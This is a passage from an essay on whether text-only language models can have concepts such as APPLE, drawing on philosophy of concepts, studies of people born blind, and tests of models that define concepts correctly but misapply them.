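| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Both after training on feedback about truth; otherwise reference only in limited cases |
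| Søgaard | Both, from its internal structure and its links with people |

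## Where the views part: what counts as having the same concept

Philosophers who disagree about whether a text-only model has the concept APPLE often agree that it can answer questions about apples and suggest recipes for them, but cannot pick one up or taste it. They disagree about which abilities a learner needs in order to have the concept. Five tests recur in the dispute, and each has different supporters.

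| Test | Apple task | Who gives it most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The learner says "The apples in that crate are ripe." The apples are unripe, but the pears beside them are ripe. If the learner has said something false, it was talking about apples. | Fodor, Putnam, Burge |
| Inference | The learner hears that there is an apple in a paper bag, and concludes that the thing in the bag grew on a tree and will go brown if someone cuts it. | Conceptual-role theorists |
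| Picking out | The learner hands over the apples from a tray of apples, quinces, tomatoes and billiard balls. | Harnad |
| Similarity | The learner says whether an apple is more like a pear or an onion, and how good an example of a fruit it is. | Prototype and exemplar theorists |
| Acquaintance | With nothing to eat in the house, the learner calls to mind what a sour apple looks and tastes like. | Locke, Hume |

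A learner can pass some of these tests and fail others. When Putnam says "beech", he refers to beeches, although he cannot pick one out. A machine that sorts fruit on a conveyor belt may pick out apples perfectly but draw no conclusions about them. Performance alone cannot show whether a learner passes the tests of reference and acquaintance. If a machine with a chemical sensor identified apple juice every time, we would still not know whether it was aware of any taste.

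Psychologists have mostly judged whether someone has a concept by whether they can pick out examples of it. Fodor (2004) preferred what he called a Cartesian view, in which having the concept APPLE means being able to think about apples, whether or not one can recognise them.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea answers a commentator's question about language models by treating "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. An undemanding definition might require only that a thinker can combine its representations freely, which could include young children, some animals and some computer systems. A demanding one might also require working memory, control of attention and the ability to draw on systems for sensing and moving. Shea holds that current chatbots do not think in this richer way, whether or not we call their representations concepts. Ellie Pavlick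 told Quanta Magazine that asking for a yes or no on whether a model has meaning misdirects the conversation. Rule and Piantadosi treat having a concept as a matter of degree and propose a measure of it based on information theory.

These are sensible ways to avoid arguing over a word, but the choice of test still has consequences. If a model's word "apple" does not refer to apples, for example, the model cannot be mistaken about them.

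### Knowing words and knowing things

The philosopher Diego Marconi similarly divides competence with words into two kinds in *On the Structure of Lexical Competence* (1995). Inferential competence is knowledge of how words relate to other words, and referential competence is knowledge of how words relate to the world through perception. In an example from *Lexical Competence*, a blog post about his later book, inferential competence allows someone to conclude that an apple is a fruit, while referential competence allows them to say "apple" when they see one, which Marconi calls naming, and to pick one out when they hear the word, which he calls application.

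Referential competence is an ability that a speaker has, so it differs from reference. Putnam lacks it with "beech".

Some patients with brain damage can still relate words to other words but lose much of their ability to apply words to things, and others show the reverse. *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing* (Marconi, Manenti and colleagues, 2012) reviews such cases. One patient, JB, could name only 45.5% of the things he saw, and was right 70% of the time when matching a word to one of several similar pictures. Yet he made no mistakes in matching words to definitions or to related words. Another patient, ORL, had the opposite problem, which is rarer. She named 95% to 100% of objects and pictures correctly but scored 12% on a test of word associations. Patients can also name things correctly but fail to pick them out when given the name. When DT had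 to point to one of two pictures, he named both correctly and then pointed at random.

Marconi and colleagues also scanned healthy people's brains and found that inferential and referential tasks activated a large shared network. Inferential tasks additionally engaged areas of the left temporal lobe, while referential tasks engaged an area on the underside of the right hemisphere that helps process objects. Calzavarini adds in *Inferential and Referential Lexical Competence* that each competence seems to depend on several connected systems rather than a single one.

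The patients show that skill at inference is poor evidence that someone can pick things out. They also show that failing to pick things out does not prove that someone lacks the concept, since JB's injury may have blocked the route from his eyes to knowledge that was still intact. A defender of text-only models could say that these models resemble JB, because they have the knowledge but no route to it from the senses. But JB may have acquired much of his knowledge by seeing things in the years before his injury.

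### The chef and the person who cannot smell

The experience view has a difficulty even when applied only to people. Suppose the concept APPLE is made of a person's encounters with apples. A chef can tell a dozen varieties apart by their aroma, while someone born without a sense of smell knows apples by their look, feel, crunch, sweetness and sourness. Their encounters differ, so they should have different concepts. On this view, if the chef says that apples go well with cheese and the other person denies it, they would not really be disagreeing.

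Fodor thought this problem, which philosophers call the problem of publicity, ruled out most theories of concepts. His argument, discussed in Lalumera's *Are Concepts Public?* (2005), uses water as an example. If Anna's concept WATER differs from everyone else's, then only Anna has ever wanted a drink of water. The generalisation that thirsty people seek water applies only to her, and other people mean something different by those words. Psychology and conversation would then be impossible.

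Defenders of the experience view have three main replies. Each also makes it easier for some kind of machine to share the concept.

Prinz's first reply is that people's default proxytypes give them a shared core. The default for apples contains noticeable features that most apples have and few other things do, so people with similar senses who live among similar apples should form much the same default. *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), a critical review of Prinz's book of the same name, points out that Prinz admits the match is imperfect, because theoretical knowledge affects the default and varies between people. The reply also does little to explain how the person who cannot smell could share the concept, if aroma is part of the default. A machine trained on photographs might learn the visual part of the core. A text-only model could learn that apples are round, crisp and sweet, but this would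 count as sharing the core only if the core can include facts as well as perceptual records.

Prinz's second reply is that concepts only need to be similar. With Andy Clark, he argued that similarity is enough to explain why people point to the same animal when they say "mule". Fodor objected that similarity presupposes identity. We would judge two people's concepts similar because they share beliefs, such as that apples are sweet, but they can share that belief only if they already share the concepts APPLE and SWEET. Lalumera answers that the shared parts could be remembered images or the ability to tell one flavour from another, rather than beliefs or concepts. This is a good answer to Fodor, but *Furnishing the Mind* is open to a different objection. Prinz rejected rival theories because they could not guarantee identical concepts, then relaxed that requirement when his own theory failed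 it. One of his examples against the rivals was that a person who learned about dogs from Rottweilers and another who learned from chihuahuas would have different images of dogs.

If similar concepts count as shared, the answer depends on what we compare. Suppose the chef's concept has perceptual records of five things: the look of apples, their feel, their crunch, their sweet and sour taste, and their aroma. The person who cannot smell has four of these records, a machine with only a camera has one, and a text-only model has none. But if we count true statements about each of the five instead, the text-only model may have all five. Prinz counts perceptual records, and treats two of them as the same if they respond to the same appearances. By that rule, a camera system that responded to the same looks as a person would share the visual part of APPLE, whatever its hardware and whether or not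 it was conscious.

The third reply is that people share a concept if their concepts refer to the same thing. Lalumera considers this enough for communication to begin. Two people who associate different images with the Eiffel Tower can still talk about it, because each has some way of keeping track of the same building. Their concepts then become more alike as they exchange information. Many people learned about Napoleon and mortgages entirely from others, so we would expect their concepts of them to be similar.

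This reply solves the sharing problem most completely and makes it easiest for machines to share our concepts. If only reference matters, two thinkers can have the same concept however much its format and the encounters behind it differ. A text-only model would share APPLE with the chef if its word referred to apples, perhaps by deference to the people who wrote its training text. Lalumera does require a thinker to have some means of keeping track of the thing. An opponent could deny that reading about apples provides this, but could no longer object simply that the model has never tasted one.

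### What Mary lacks

The test of acquaintance is the hardest for a machine to pass. The philosopher Frank Jackson made the best-known argument about it in 1982. He described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and how eyes and brains respond to it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what seeing red is like. He concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, though he later changed his mind.

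Many philosophers who reject Jackson's conclusion still agree that Mary gains something. David Lewis thought she gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it when she sees it again. Others, including Brian Loar, think she gains a new way of thinking about an experience she had already studied. They call this a phenomenal concept, which on the usual account a person can have only by undergoing the experience. Locke's claim about the taste of pineapple is an early version of this idea.

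Derek Ball and Michael Tye have denied that there are any concepts of this kind. Before her release, Mary can wonder what it is like to see red, and afterwards she can say that she now knows. The experience seems to answer her earlier question, which it could do only if the question and the answer involve the same concept. Mary could think about the experience of red before her release by relying on people who had had it, just as Burge's patient could think about arthritis despite his confusion.

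A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that Mary ends up with two concepts of one experience. Shea gives the standard example of Babylonian astronomers who had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star without realising that both were Venus. In the same way, Mary might have a borrowed concept of seeing red and then gain another from her own experience. This fits her earlier curiosity and her surprise, so Ball and Tye's argument does not seem decisive.

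### Whether the taste is part of APPLE

Even if phenomenal concepts exist, Mary's case directly concerns concepts of experiences, while APPLE is a concept of a fruit. A text-only model might therefore lack the concept TASTE-OF-APPLE but still have APPLE, unless TASTE-OF-APPLE is part of APPLE.

One reason to include taste in the concept of an apple is that it helps explain what people do. Someone who reads "apple" on a menu may order one because the word brings the taste to mind. Shea notes an influential case for including sensory images, emotions and evaluations in accounts of how people think about things. A learner who knew only the botany and prices of apples would seem to miss much of why people care about them.

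One argument against making taste part of the concept APPLE is that a blindfolded diner chewing a piece of fruit can sensibly wonder whether it is apple. She is fully aware of the taste, so if it were part of APPLE, her doubt would be puzzling. The reasoning is the same as with the two concepts of Venus, but it may prove too much. She could also wonder whether a thing that looks like an apple is one, or whether apples grow on trees. If we remove every part of APPLE that a person can doubt, we are left with something like Fodor's symbol with no parts, which an empiricist has no reason to accept.

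A better argument comes from the person born without smell, who buys, peels and bakes apples and complains that other people make too much fuss about the flavour. If the full flavour were a required part of the concept APPLE, this person could not think about apples, and so could not have that complaint. More plausibly, they have the concept but lack part of what most people know about the taste.

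An empiricist can make the weaker claim that a thinker needs *some* experience of apples, but no particular experience. The chef, the person who cannot smell and an adult born blind would then have the concept, and a text-only model would not. But neither would the child in the far north who has only heard about apples from a sailor. To include her, the empiricist could adopt Locke's position, which requires only experience of simpler qualities. The dispute then shifts from the taste of apples to whether any concept can start from words alone.

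### Why a correct definition is not enough

The inference test is harder to apply to language models than it seems. An examiner can ask a model what an apple is, but a correct definition is weaker evidence of having the concept when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

A definition is a useful test of people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Suppose an examiner has ten objects, including a Granny Smith and a wax apple. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to divide them into apples and non-apples. Suppose people use only three of these divisions: the correct one, one that admits only red apples, and one that admits anything that looks like an apple. Two questions are then enough, because anyone who accepts the Granny Smith and rejects the wax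 apple must be using the correct division. But if a machine might use any of the 1,024 divisions, the same two answers leave 256 possibilities, only one of which is correct.

Mancoridis and colleagues use "keystone" for a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Formally, an interpretation *f* marks each item as a valid use of the concept or not, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of items *S* is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere, and no smaller set would do. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on a keystone but not everywhere.

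To look for such cases, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when their definitions were correct, they misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. They also failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example of a concept they had defined correctly, and 40% of those that involved editing one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

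Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and later judge them. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in roughly a third of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the reasoning models did not have a similar advantage on another measure, in which models wrote, answered and graded their own questions.

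According to the same post, students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and the study has no human results for comparison. This is a fair criticism of the claim that no human would make such errors. The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the 32 concepts was an everyday object. A model might do much better with APPLE than with slant rhyme.

Other studies have found a similar gap. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explained perfectly how to compare decimals but did not reliably compare them, for instance 9.9 and 9.11. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three newer models had to work out and apply a law of an invented physics, in which quantities in four domains all decay at the same rate. None of 15 trials passed every stage. Typically, a model stated the decay rule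 correctly and then calculated with ordinary physics. This task is much harder than sorting fruit, but it also separates stating a rule from using it.

Even if later models apply every concept they can define, examiners will still have to check that they do. For APPLE, examiners could describe unfamiliar cases, such as an apple carved from soap or a pear grafted onto an apple tree, and see whether the model's answers fit its definition and one another. This would be a better test of inference, though a text-only model could pass it without being able to pick out an apple.

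### Three questions that evidence can answer

Experiments can't settle which of the five tests defines the concept. But the views also differ in what they predict learners can do, and researchers can investigate three questions that bear on those predictions.

If concepts consist largely of perceptual records, people born blind should understand and group visible things differently from sighted people, especially where touch cannot replace sight, as with colour. Large differences in how the two groups understand colour would favour the experience view. If blind people instead drew the same inferences about colour and judged the same colours to be similar, that would support either the view that language can supply much of a concept or the rationalist view that much of its structure is innate. APPLE is a weaker test, because blind people can learn about apples through their other senses.

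Researchers can test how much of the structure of human similarity judgements can be learned from text by comparing a text-only model's judgements with people's, using the agreement between different groups of people as a ceiling. A model that came close to this ceiling even for tastes, smells and colours would support conceptual-role theories. If it matched people on what things are for but not on how they look or taste, that would support the view that experience supplies something people do not put into words. Even a perfect match would not settle whether the model passes the tests of reference and acquaintance.

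To test whether sensors or action close any remaining gap, researchers need to compare models that differ in whether they receive images or control a body, but differ as little as possible in size and amount of training. If images improved a model's knowledge of how apples look, that would favour an experience view that takes experience to mean sensory information. If only a robot that gripped and dropped things improved, that would favour Gibson, Dreyfus and others who emphasise action. If neither helped, the text might already have contained the missing information, or the model might lack the starting structure that rationalists think a learner needs. Someone who thinks the concept APPLE requires conscious experience could accept any of these results, because none would show whether the machine was conscious.

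## Evidence from people born blind

People born blind have to learn from others that apples are red or green. A study that Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill published in 2007 comes closest to testing how this affects a blind person's concept of an apple. They named three things at a time and asked blind and sighted people which was the odd one out. The American Scholar illustrates the task with a banana, a pineapple and a lime. Someone thinking of colour would probably reject the lime, because the other two are yellow, while someone thinking of sharp tastes might reject the banana. Rejecting one item means treating the other two as the most alike, so researchers can use the answers to many such questions to work out how similar a person considers each pair.

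Colour influenced how sighted people judged fruits and vegetables, but not how blind people judged them. Most of the blind participants could name the colours, but Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) point out in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that even those who named them correctly made less use of them. The two groups did not differ in their judgements of household items, for which colour matters less.

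Two people can know the same facts about three objects and still disagree about which is the odd one out. In an invented example, both rate an apple, a tomato and a pear from 0 to 1 on colour (from red to green) and on sweetness. They give the apple 0.1 and 0.7, the tomato 0 and 0.3, and the pear 0.7 and 0.7. If both scales count equally, the apple differs from the tomato by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and from the pear by 0.6, while the tomato and the pear differ by 1.1. The apple and the tomato are closest, so the pear is the odd one out. If colour has no weight, the apple and the pear do not differ, so the tomato is the odd one out.

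Connolly's result is good evidence that sight affects which features people rely on, but it does not show that sighted people store those features in a visual code. A defender of the experience view can say that colour is part of a sighted person's concept of an apple, while a blind person only has a fact about colour stored alongside the concept. But someone whose concepts were entirely amodal would also learn to ignore a feature they could not use, and blind shoppers choose a ripe pear by squeezing and smelling it, not by its colour.

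### The order of the colours

Colour words are a harder test than the names of fruit. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked six adults born blind and fourteen sighted adults to compare nine colour names, two at a time. They used a statistical method that places similar colours close together on a map. The sighted people's answers formed a circle from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet, while the blind people's formed only two clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool ones.

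Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, repeated the test with more people: sixteen students blind from early infancy, sixteen who had lost their sight later, and sixteen who could see. Each ranked all 36 pairs of colour names from most to least similar. This time all three groups produced the circle, and the early-blind group differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. Some participants said they had used the rainbow or a colour wheel as a guide, but their circles were no better than the others'. The early-blind students said they had learned about colours mostly from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

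The group circle hides a lot of variation between individuals. The two-dimensional map accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44% in those of the early-blind students. It accounted for more than half of the variation in each sighted student's rankings, but did so for only seven of the sixteen early-blind students. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis later also found that blind and sighted people gave similar answers on average, but that blind individuals varied more. So language can convey the order of the colours, but less reliably than sight does.

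Marmor also noted that the test leaves out the ability to recognise colours. A person who knows that red is closer to orange than to green may still be unable to say which of two cards is red. In the terms Marconi later used, blind people have inferential but not referential competence with colour words.

The circle alone would not settle which colour is red, but blind people also know what colours are associated with. In 2021 Saysani and colleagues asked people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast, and blind people's answers resembled those of sighted people. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that early-blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Blind people can feel heat and weight and can taste an unripe apple. Associations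 like these connect red to things blind people have experienced, which helps to distinguish it from its neighbours.

Blind people's grasp of how colours vary is also fairly detailed. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim asked people to judge sentences comparing the colours of two objects. It sounds natural to call one red fruit redder than another, but odd to call it redder than a blue one. Blind participants shared this preference, though less strongly than sighted participants. In *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) compared how 25 blind and 22 sighted speakers understood verbs for seeing and for giving off light. Both groups distinguished staring, which is intense and prolonged, from peeking, which is brief. They also distinguished a flash from a glow by brightness and rhythm.

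This knowledge starts early. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that people can tell colours only with their eyes, and that physical things have colours but ideas do not. She also knew that her dog was golden and that grass was green. Locke's story of the blind man who compared scarlet to a trumpet therefore understates what blind people understand about colour. But none of these studies tested Locke's main point, which was about whether a blind person knows what scarlet looks like.

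### Elephants with fur

Blind people could learn what things look like by remembering descriptions, such as that elephants are grey, or by inferring it from other things they know. Kim and colleagues compared these explanations by testing twenty people born blind and twenty sighted people on the appearance of common animals. Large animals such as rhinoceroses are useful for this test because few people in either group have ever handled one.

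In the main task, participants sorted cards naming thirty animals, in Braille or print, into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile, and then correlated the groups' results.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group compared with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
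| Average blind individual compared with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Average sighted individual compared with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| How easily sighted people put the feature into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last row gives an index that rises when people need fewer words to describe a feature and agree more on the words. Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two, such as "white" or "black and white", while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. Yet blind people agreed with sighted people most about shape and least about colour, the opposite of what we would expect if they learned mainly from descriptions.

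Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but can infer little about a swan's colour from knowing that it is a bird. This would explain why between 30% and 50% of the blind participants mistakenly said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said they have bare skin. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, but most sighted participants said skin.

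In another task, participants chose which of three animals differed most in shape from the others. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two are tall and long-necked. But 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

Locke would have explained the main result by saying that blind people learn shape and texture, but not colour, through touch. Kim and colleagues admit that their data cannot fully rule this out. His explanation accounts for the low agreement on colour, but not for the answers that elephants are furry. Those answers require an inference from the kind of animal, or some other process that produces the same mistakes.

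### What people say about elephants

Two groups of critics thought that patterns in language might produce such answers. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan argued in 2019 that blind people could acquire visual knowledge from the statistics of how words occur together. A learner could infer that crows have feathers, without being told, if "crow" appears in much the same contexts as "sparrow" and "wing". The same process might lead a learner to think that elephants are furry, because "elephant" shares many contexts with the names of furry animals.

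In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colours* (2019), Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis objected that people do not necessarily talk about what they can easily describe. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colour words used with the thirty animals. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one, as with "white elephant". Only a quarter of the colour descriptions gave the typical colour. Speakers seldom mention what listeners already know, so they rarely call an elephant grey. If blind people learn from descriptions, such misleading ones would explain why their answers about colour were so inconsistent.

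Kim and colleagues replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019) that many of the odd pairings came from names like the Pink Panther and the Red Lion Hotel. Blind people were not misled by these names, since they were still more likely to give an animal's typical colour than an untypical one. People interpret what they hear, so someone who hears "this crow is white" can conclude that crows are usually some other colour, because otherwise the speaker would not have mentioned it.

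The reply is convincing against the idea that blind people simply track which colour words appear with which animals. But Ostarek and colleagues' count still undermines much of the original argument against learning from descriptions, because that argument assumed that people often mention colours that are easy to name. They also object that a person has to learn that an ostrich is a bird, probably from language, so learning from descriptions and inferring from an animal's kind can't be separate.

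Other results suggest that blind people rely on patterns of word use more than sighted people do. In a 2023 study by Giorgia Anceresi and colleagues, word statistics predicted blind people's responses in a word-recognition task better than sighted people's. Erin Campbell and colleagues reported in 2025 that blind children hear much the same language as sighted children, even for highly visual words, so they do not seem to get special help from the adults around them.

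### Knowing why bananas match

A learner who only tracked words would have trouble with questions about why things have the colours they do. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups thought that two bananas would probably match, and that two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), the blind participants understood why. A stop sign's colour helps it do its job, whereas a car works equally well in any colour.

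Blind participants were much less sure of the colours themselves. All the sighted people said carrots are orange, but only about half of the blind people did. This reverses a common reading of Locke, on which a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would have no deeper understanding of colour. Rosen reports in *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* that the researchers also asked about invented objects from an imaginary island. Nobody could have heard those objects described, so participants had to reason about them.

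Some of this reasoning may have little to do with colour itself. Someone who believes that members of a natural kind resemble one another could predict that two bananas will match in any property, even an unfamiliar one. The answer about stop signs is better evidence, because it requires knowing what people use colour for. Even so, the results concern what causes things to have their colours, which someone could understand without knowing how the colours look.

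### Touch takes a larger part

Psychologists often measure how much a concept involves each sense by asking people to rate how much they experience the thing through sight, touch and so on. These ratings are called sensorimotor norms. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) collected them from 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers. Participants rated 100 nouns from 0 to 5 for each of six kinds of sensation. The nouns included animals, musical instruments, objects known by touch, things with a strong smell, and foods such as bananas, lemons and plums.

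The two groups did not differ reliably in their ratings for vision, which averaged 4.09 among blind people and 4.36 among sighted people. Blind people gave higher ratings for touch than sighted people did, 3.35 compared with 2.74. This difference appeared for every kind of thing except animals, and most of the animals listed were ones people seldom handle, such as alligators and storks.

The equal ratings for vision are weaker evidence than they seem. Speed and colleagues asked how far *people* experience each thing by seeing it, because they assumed that blind participants would answer 0 for everything if asked about themselves. A blind person who gives a plum a high rating for vision may know only that sighted people look at plums. The groups also agreed less about which things are the most visual than about which are the most tactile, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.93. Blind people thought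 perfume much less visual than sighted people did, perhaps because they have no experience of the bottles. Similarly, Petilli and Marelli (2024) found in *Visual Intuitions in the Absence of Visual Experience* that how often something appears in photographs predicts how easy people think it is to imagine, but less well for blind people.

Gestures may reveal knowledge that people don't put into words. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey each word without speaking. Blind participants gestured fewer of the words for animals and for large objects that people don't pick up, such as bridges. The groups did not differ significantly in how many words they could gesture for things people handle.

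The gestures themselves often differed. For "spoon", sighted people tended to mime eating, while blind people used their hands to show the hollow of the bowl. For "bread", one sighted person mimed cutting a loaf and one blind person mimed smelling it. For "banana", both groups might start by miming peeling it, but sighted people were more likely to go on to mime eating it or trace its outline. Blind people have seen few or no gestures, so some of these differences may come from lack of practice rather than different concepts. Mamus and colleagues point out that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both groups favoured the same general type of gesture for each kind of thing.

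The same participants listed features of each thing. Blind people mentioned colour and shininess less often than sighted people, and texture and animal sounds more often. When they did mention colour, they tended to say only that something was colourful, whereas sighted people named a particular colour. Alessandro Lenci and colleagues had found a related difference among Italian speakers when they compiled *BLIND* (2013), a collection of such lists. For concrete things, blind people gave fewer perceptual features, such as a pencil being cylindrical, and more associated things, such as paper.

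These results support a modest version of the experience view. A person's conception of an ordinary thing reflects the senses through which they have encountered it, and a blind person's conception of an apple probably gives more weight to its firmness and smell than a sighted person's does. But all the participants knew what the words meant.

### Inside the scanner

Sorting tasks and lists reveal little about the format in which people store knowledge, but brain imaging can add some evidence. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, scanned 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people while they judged how similar two words were in meaning. The words included names for animals and places, verbs for sounds and for actions of the hand and mouth, and verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" for events that people can perceive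 only by sight.

For the light verbs, the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable, but the groups agreed less about animals. A preprint of *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that one group's judgements accounted for 87% of the variation in the other's for mouth actions, but only 47% for mammals and 37% for birds. Blind people also agreed less with one another about birds and mammals than sighted people did. The researchers had left out one blind volunteer whose judgements were far from the group's, so the true variation among blind people may be slightly larger.

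In sighted people, thinking about living things activates the precuneus, an area near the midline of the brain, and words for events activate part of the left temporal lobe. The scans showed both responses in people born blind, which rules out some researchers' explanation that such responses come from retrieving visual memories. In *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, Bedny and Saxe (2012) had already concluded from earlier studies that blindness changes concepts only modestly. They did not attribute this to the brain being fixed from birth, since in people born blind, areas that normally process sight take on other work, including language.

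Some brain responses differ between blind and sighted people. In a 2020 study by Roberto Bottini and colleagues, words for colours and actions activated temporal areas in blind people, while in sighted people they activated an area at the back of the brain that handles the early stages of vision. The hub-and-spoke model would predict this difference if blind people had the hub and most of the spokes but lacked the one for sight. However, the activity in the visual area might be a by-product of understanding a word, as Mahon and Caramazza argued about other sensory activity.

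These studies are strong evidence that a person can have a concept like SPARKLE without a visual record of sparkling. They do not show that sighted people lack such a record or don't use it. Two people can reach the same answer through different brain processes, and this is more likely when one of them is blind, because blind people's brains reuse visual areas for language. Ostarek and Bottini report evidence that blind people may understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do, possibly because they have these extra areas available for language.

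### How many colours a storybook has

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and a language model how many colours each of sixty manufactured things was likely to have. They grouped the things into thirty pairs. The two things in a pair had similar shapes, but having many colours would help only one of them serve its purpose. For example, they paired a fairy-tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

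Nineteen people born blind took part, along with two groups of sighted people. The researchers correlated each person's answers with the average answers of the larger sighted group, which had forty members. The correlation averaged 0.59 for blind individuals and 0.72 for sighted individuals. The researchers then gave the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023. Its answers correlated with those of individual people at about 0.50, whether the people were blind or sighted.

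Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the things that benefit from them. The blind participants' reasons suggested that they had thought about what the makers wanted. One said that fairy-tale books are usually for children and that colours catch a child's attention, whereas a sighted person mentioned the colourful books at home. GPT-4's reason for the storybook was similar to the blind participant's. Although it had never seen a manual, it referred to "most I've seen" in its reason for that object.

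Knowing that children's things are colourful could produce a good overall correlation without much detailed knowledge. The researchers therefore also compared the items within each pair, for example by subtracting the number of colours given to the manual from the number given to the storybook. Comparing these differences shows whether two groups agree on how much more colourful one item is than the other.

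| Comparison | All sixty things, averaged over individuals | Differences within pairs, using group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The two columns use different methods, so figures can only be compared within a column. In the second column, GPT-4's answers matched those of blind people fairly well, but their agreement with sighted people's answers was too weak to distinguish from chance. This may be because blind people and GPT-4 both had to rely on language for their information, while sighted people could also remember particular books and sweets. For example, a sighted person may remember that a certain kind of packet is duller than its purpose suggests, which people are unlikely to have written about.

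These figures are imprecise, however, because they rest on only thirty pairs. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8 with blind people, and from about −0.1 to 0.5 with sighted people. The first column may also make GPT-4 look worse than a comparison with single individuals would, because an average over forty people is steadier than one respondent's answers. Some of GPT-4's answers were still odd, especially its very high estimate for scrapbooking tape.

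Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people use an intuitive theory of why makers colour things as they do. They leave open whether GPT-4 has a similar theory or draws its answers from far more text than a person could remember. We can't tell which from the correlations, because either method would lead to the answer that a storybook is more colourful than a manual. A better test would be to ask about newly invented objects with unusual purposes, such as a toy for children who find bright colours distressing, and see whether the answers changed to suit those purposes.

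### How far the comparison with machines goes

Blind people touch, smell and eat apples, which a text-only model cannot do. They can also relate what they learn about things they cannot perceive to things they can. A blind child who hears that red is a warm colour has felt warmth, and one who hears that colours fade can compare this with a sound dying away. The studies show that language can add a great deal to what a person knows about a sense they lack, but they cannot show that language would be enough for a learner with no senses.

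The evidence therefore does little to weaken Harnad's argument about dictionaries, because a blind person has thousands of words grounded directly in experience. Piantadosi and Hill can also cite the studies as support, because much of what "red" means to a blind person seems to come from its relations to other concepts. But those relations lead back to things the person has experienced, such as heat and ripeness.

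Blind people also have the same kind of brain as sighted people. If rationalists are right about what is innate in infants, blind infants have it too, and it could help them infer what elephants look like from a few facts about mammals. A language model lacks this innate start but has far more text, so a blind person and a model that give the same answer about the colour of a carrot may have reached it in very different ways.

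The groups in these studies were also small, usually between 15 and 30 blind people. Six of Speed and colleagues' seventeen participants and eighteen of Mamus and colleagues' thirty could tell light from dark. A few of Speed and colleagues' participants had lost their sight after their second birthday, and one as late as five, by which age a child has normally seen many apples.

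## Evidence from models trained on text

Whatever a text-only model gets right about how apples look, feel and taste must come from what people have written. Researchers test how much it gets right by comparing its judgements, or the distances between its internal vectors, with people's judgements.

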